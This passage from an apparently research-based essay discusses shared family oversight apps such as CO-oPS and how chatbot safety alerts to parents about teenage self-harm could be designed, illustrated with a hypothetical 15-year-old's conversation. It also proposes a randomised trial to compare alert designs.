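### Sharing control with a teenager

Most of the tools those parents described would let the parent watch the child. In *From Parental Control to Joint Family Oversight*, Akter, Godfrey and colleagues (2022) tried making supervision mutual. Their Android app, CO-oPS, lets a parent and a teenager see which apps are on each other's phones and what those apps have permission to use, such as the camera or location. Either can hide an app from the other or send a message about one that looks risky.

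Nineteen pairs of parents and teenagers tried the CO-oPS app in guided video sessions. Both generations liked seeing each other's settings and thought it would help them talk. The app gave them the same controls, but the teenagers felt it wasn't their place to monitor their parents, even though both sides often thought the parents lacked the skill to look after their own phones. The teenagers were more interested in using the app to check their own phones. Parents were more willing to take their teenagers' advice than the teenagers were to take theirs.

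*Examining Caregiving Roles to Differentiate the Effects of Using a Mobile App* (Akter, Kropczynski and colleagues, 2024) followed 101 people, in 22 groups of family, friends or neighbours, who used the CO-oPS app for four weeks. Unlike a video session, the study covered what people did after the researchers had gone. The researchers asked whom each person already went to for advice about phone privacy and security, and compared these advisers with everyone else. Advisers and non-advisers both became more confident about managing privacy and security, but non-advisers gained more.

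The non-advisers had also started with less confidence, so they had more room to improve. Every group used the app, so there was no comparison group. The researchers set weekly tasks, such as checking another member's apps and warning them about unsafe ones, and a family without these tasks might stop opening the app after a few days. The study didn't measure whether anyone was safer.

In the video sessions, parents and teenagers both disliked the feature for hiding apps, and some feared it would damage trust. In the four-week study, the non-advisers hid significantly more apps than the advisers, who thought hiding defeated the purpose. The two studies had different participants, but people may well dislike secrecy in a family and still want to keep some things private themselves.

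*Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (Akter, Park and Wisniewski, 2025) reports that the teenagers in the four-week study mostly received oversight rather than giving it. Shared control was therefore quite similar to ordinary supervision, except that the teenager could see the adult's apps and keep some of their own private. That may still be an improvement. The paper describes research on an earlier app, We-Choose, in which children were more willing to accept decisions about apps when they made them with their parents.

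Families in the video sessions also considered asking grandparents, siblings and cousins to take on some of the parents' work. Parents worried that relatives would blame them for what a teenager did, and teenagers worried that strict relatives would add rules of their own. Akter, Park and Wisniewski recommend letting users choose what each relative can see. This could suit adults too. The 86-year-old woman who kept her morning routine from her son, for example, might let a neighbour, but not her son, see the settings on a companion device.

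CO-oPS doesn't cover conversations with AI. A version for chatbots could let a father and daughter see whether each other's account has memory switched on, or whether the company can train its models on their chats. In ChatGPT, a linked teenager can already see the settings that the parent controls, but not the parent's own settings. Another app, Circle of Trust, lets teenagers negotiate with their parents over which contacts to trust, and gives them more privacy when messaging those people. Similarly, a family using a chatbot might agree to keep conversations about friends and homework private but leave alerts about self-harm on.

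### Evidence that a teacher or caregiver can check

Teachers have less time for each child than parents do, and many safeguards add to their work. Saha and colleagues describe one project in which adults had to review all 180 books an AI had written for children. Youth services had a similar difficulty with monitoring, because detecting more problems created duties they didn't have the staff to meet.

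Showing adults the evidence for an AI's judgement as well as the judgement may help. If a dashboard labels a pupil "over-reliant on AI", the teacher has to read the conversation to check. If it instead shows that the pupil asked for the full answer to nine of 12 questions, and links to those questions, the teacher can look at three of them in a minute and decide whether there is a problem. Saha and colleagues found other designs that let teachers correct the AI or that indicate when there is too little evidence for a judgement. These features matter most for less experienced teachers, who may rely more on the software. An AI's stated confidence is a poor substitute for evidence, because it can be high even when the judgement is wrong.

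Caregivers could benefit from specific reports in the same way. If a woman receives a message that her father asked his companion robot about his pills four times before lunch, she has something to look into. A message that mentions only "signs of confusion" is less useful because it could mean almost anything, including that the robot misheard him.

### What goes into an alert

ChatGPT's alerts to parents differ from other designs, both real and proposed, in several ways:

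| | ChatGPT's alerts to parents | Other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mainly signs of serious self-harm or disordered eating | Meta also alerts parents when the teenager's intent is ambiguous |
| Speed | OpenAI aims for under an hour; in tests, alerts took up to three days | Some teen mental health apps phoned a guardian within 15 minutes |
| Detail | The type of concern, without a time or any of the conversation | Gaggle shows school staff what the pupil wrote |
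| Advice | General advice and places to get help | Parents have asked for advice on the particular subject |
| Follow-up | None in tests, though the conversations continued | Gaggle may ask the police to check on a pupil if nobody answers |

In tests by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, testers posing as teenagers explicitly disclosed a crisis to AI mental health apps made for that age group. A parent or guardian got a call within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The tests show that a fast response is possible, but not how the apps handle vaguer messages or how many parents they call by mistake.

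A call is also easier to justify for an app whose users are more likely to be in trouble, because a larger share of its alerts will be correct. If reviewers passed on 181 alerts a week for every 100,000 linked teenagers, as in the earlier illustration, and each call took 15 minutes, the calls would take staff about 45 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. That seems affordable for a large AI company. But a family may switch the alerts off if they get a call at two in the morning because their teenager quoted a song.

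The parents and experts who read companion chats in Yu and colleagues' study disagreed about when to alert a parent but largely agreed on what an alert should contain. They wanted some context and advice on how to raise the subject, and preferred this to a raw transcript. Individual participants suggested a risk level, a colour code for urgency, and a count of how often the subject had come up. The parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study were keener on transcripts, perhaps because some of their children were as young as six.

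Ersoz and colleagues propose that whenever ChatGPT shows a child a safety warning, the parent should be able to see a short summary that protects the child's privacy and suggests ways to start a conversation. The child would then have a good idea of what the parent knew. But warnings can appear when a child is in no danger, so parents might soon ignore the summaries if each one produced a notification.

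### One conversation shown in four ways

Suppose Ellie, who is 15, talks to ChatGPT from 11:10 to 11:50 on a Tuesday night. She starts with French homework, then describes being dropped from a group chat and wonders whether she might be gay. At 11:40 she writes that everyone would be better off without her and that she hurt herself last month. ChatGPT gives her a crisis line number and encourages her to talk to an adult, and her mother finds out at breakfast.

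If Ellie's mother gets the full transcript, she can see that Ellie wasn't quoting a song, and she can read what upset her and how ChatGPT replied. But she also learns that Ellie may be gay before Ellie has decided to tell her. Parents in Yu and colleagues' study tended to react to single alarming lines, so she might react to that one first. Reading chat logs was already the most common form of supervision in the forum posts that Berkane and colleagues studied.

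A summary that takes ten seconds to read might mention French homework, trouble with friends, hopelessness and past self-harm. The software that writes it determines whether it also reveals Ellie's question about her sexuality. If the summary presented the plot of a novel as Ellie's own life, her mother would have no way to notice.

An alert with few details would keep nearly all of the conversation private. During the tests, ChatGPT sent one that referred to a recent prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". Ellie's mother would know to ask about it, but not whether Ellie wrote the prompt last night or last week.

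A fuller alert could add the time and some first words:

> At 11:40 last night, Ellie wrote something that suggests she may be thinking about suicide. A trained reviewer has checked it. Please talk to her before school. You could start with: "I got a message that worried me. I'm not angry. Are you safe right now?"

The suggested words follow OpenAI's existing advice to parents. Giving the time takes away a little more of Ellie's privacy, since her mother now knows she was on her phone at 11:40 and might be tempted to start the conversation with that instead.

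| What her mother gets | What it lets her do | What it reveals about Ellie | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Judge the context and check ChatGPT's advice | Everything she wrote | 13 of 24 parents wanted transcripts |
| Summary | See the main subjects quickly | Whatever the software includes | 8 of 24 parents wanted summaries |
| Bare alert | Ask whether Ellie is all right | That she may have mentioned suicide or self-harm | 20 of 24 parents wanted alerts; tests checked only whether they arrived |
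| Alert with a time and first words | Act before school and start calmly | The same, and that she was up late | Parents and experts asked for context and advice |

The fuller alert looks like the best of the four for a teenager of Ellie's age, because it adds what her mother most needs and reveals very little more. This judgement is based on reasoning, because the evidence in the table covers only what people want or whether a message arrived.

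There is even less evidence about the first words than about the alerts, and researchers have hardly begun to test which words help. The choice could matter, and parents differ in what they say. In the posts Berkane and colleagues studied, one parent told a daughter that "the thoughts she's having are normal", while another wrote, "we've told her she's addicted". *SafeTalkCoach* (2026) describes software that simulates conversations between parents and teenagers about sensitive health topics, though simulated teenagers may not react as real ones would. Its developers had no set of real conversations with human ratings to compare against, so they relied mostly on automated measures and an AI model's judgements, and people checked only some of the conversations for common mistakes.

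*Adapting AI to the Moment* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a prototype that supports parents while they talk to their child. Parents choose beforehand which kinds of help they want from the AI, and can comment on the conversation afterwards. Live support might help a parent who gets stuck after the first sentence, but it could also put off a teenager whose mother keeps glancing at a screen.

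Ellie's mother might still need to know more after they talk. Driscoll and colleagues suggest making privacy the default and giving parents more access only for a stated purpose and a limited time, with the child knowing about each change. For example, Ellie could agree to show her mother only the last ten minutes of the conversation. Some of the designs that Saha and colleagues reviewed include a consent gate, which lets the child refuse before information reaches a parent. Such a gate still needs a rule for emergencies, because a suicidal teenager may refuse.

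If Ellie were afraid of her mother, none of the four messages would be safe, however carefully the company worded them.

### A trial to find out which alert helps

Parents' preferences are useful evidence about which tools they might switch on, which matters because so few use the tools they have. Those preferences are weaker evidence about which tools help. In the Chilean trial, information about downloads made the most difference to heavy users whose parents hadn't seen a problem, and those parents would probably never have asked for that information.

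Researchers could compare the bare alert with the one that also suggests a time to talk and opening words, without leaving any family with less than it has now. They could start with an actor playing an invented teenager. Each parent would receive one of the two alerts about the teenager and then talk to the actor. Clinicians who didn't know which alert the parent had received would rate whether the parent asked about safety, listened and avoided blame. If parents recited the suggested words like a script, the designers could fix that before using the alert with real families.

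After that, a chatbot company could randomly assign families who agreed to take part to one of the two alerts. A week after each alert, independent researchers would privately ask the teenager whether the parent's response had helped or led to punishment, and whether the teenager had seen a professional. They should follow up on false alarms too, because parents can't tell them from real ones and may handle them badly. Six months later, to learn some of the ways teenagers adapt to a safeguard, they would ask whether the teenager had unlinked the account, moved to another chatbot or stopped confiding in anyone.

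Suppose a parent's response helps in 50% of real crises after a bare alert and in 60% after the fuller one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need answers from about 390 teenagers in each group, or 780 in all. On the earlier illustrative figures, reviewers would pass on 81 real alerts a week for every 100,000 linked teenagers. A trial of 100,000 would therefore take about ten weeks if every teenager with a real alert answered, and about seven months if a third did. A university that recruited 1,000 families would need more than 18 years. The trial therefore needs a company's cooperation, but outside researchers should hold the data and be free to publish unwelcome results.

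Testing transcripts would require a separate trial, probably with younger children. A fifteen-year-old who knew that a parent would read every word might change what they wrote or write elsewhere.

Comparing two kinds of alert also can't show whether alerts help at all, and a company could hardly switch off existing alerts to find out. It could test this when it introduces alerts about a new subject, which it could do gradually, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT for Teens. If it switched on the new alerts for families in random order over a couple of months, researchers could compare how many teenagers had seen a doctor among those whose parents could already get the alerts and those whose parents could not.
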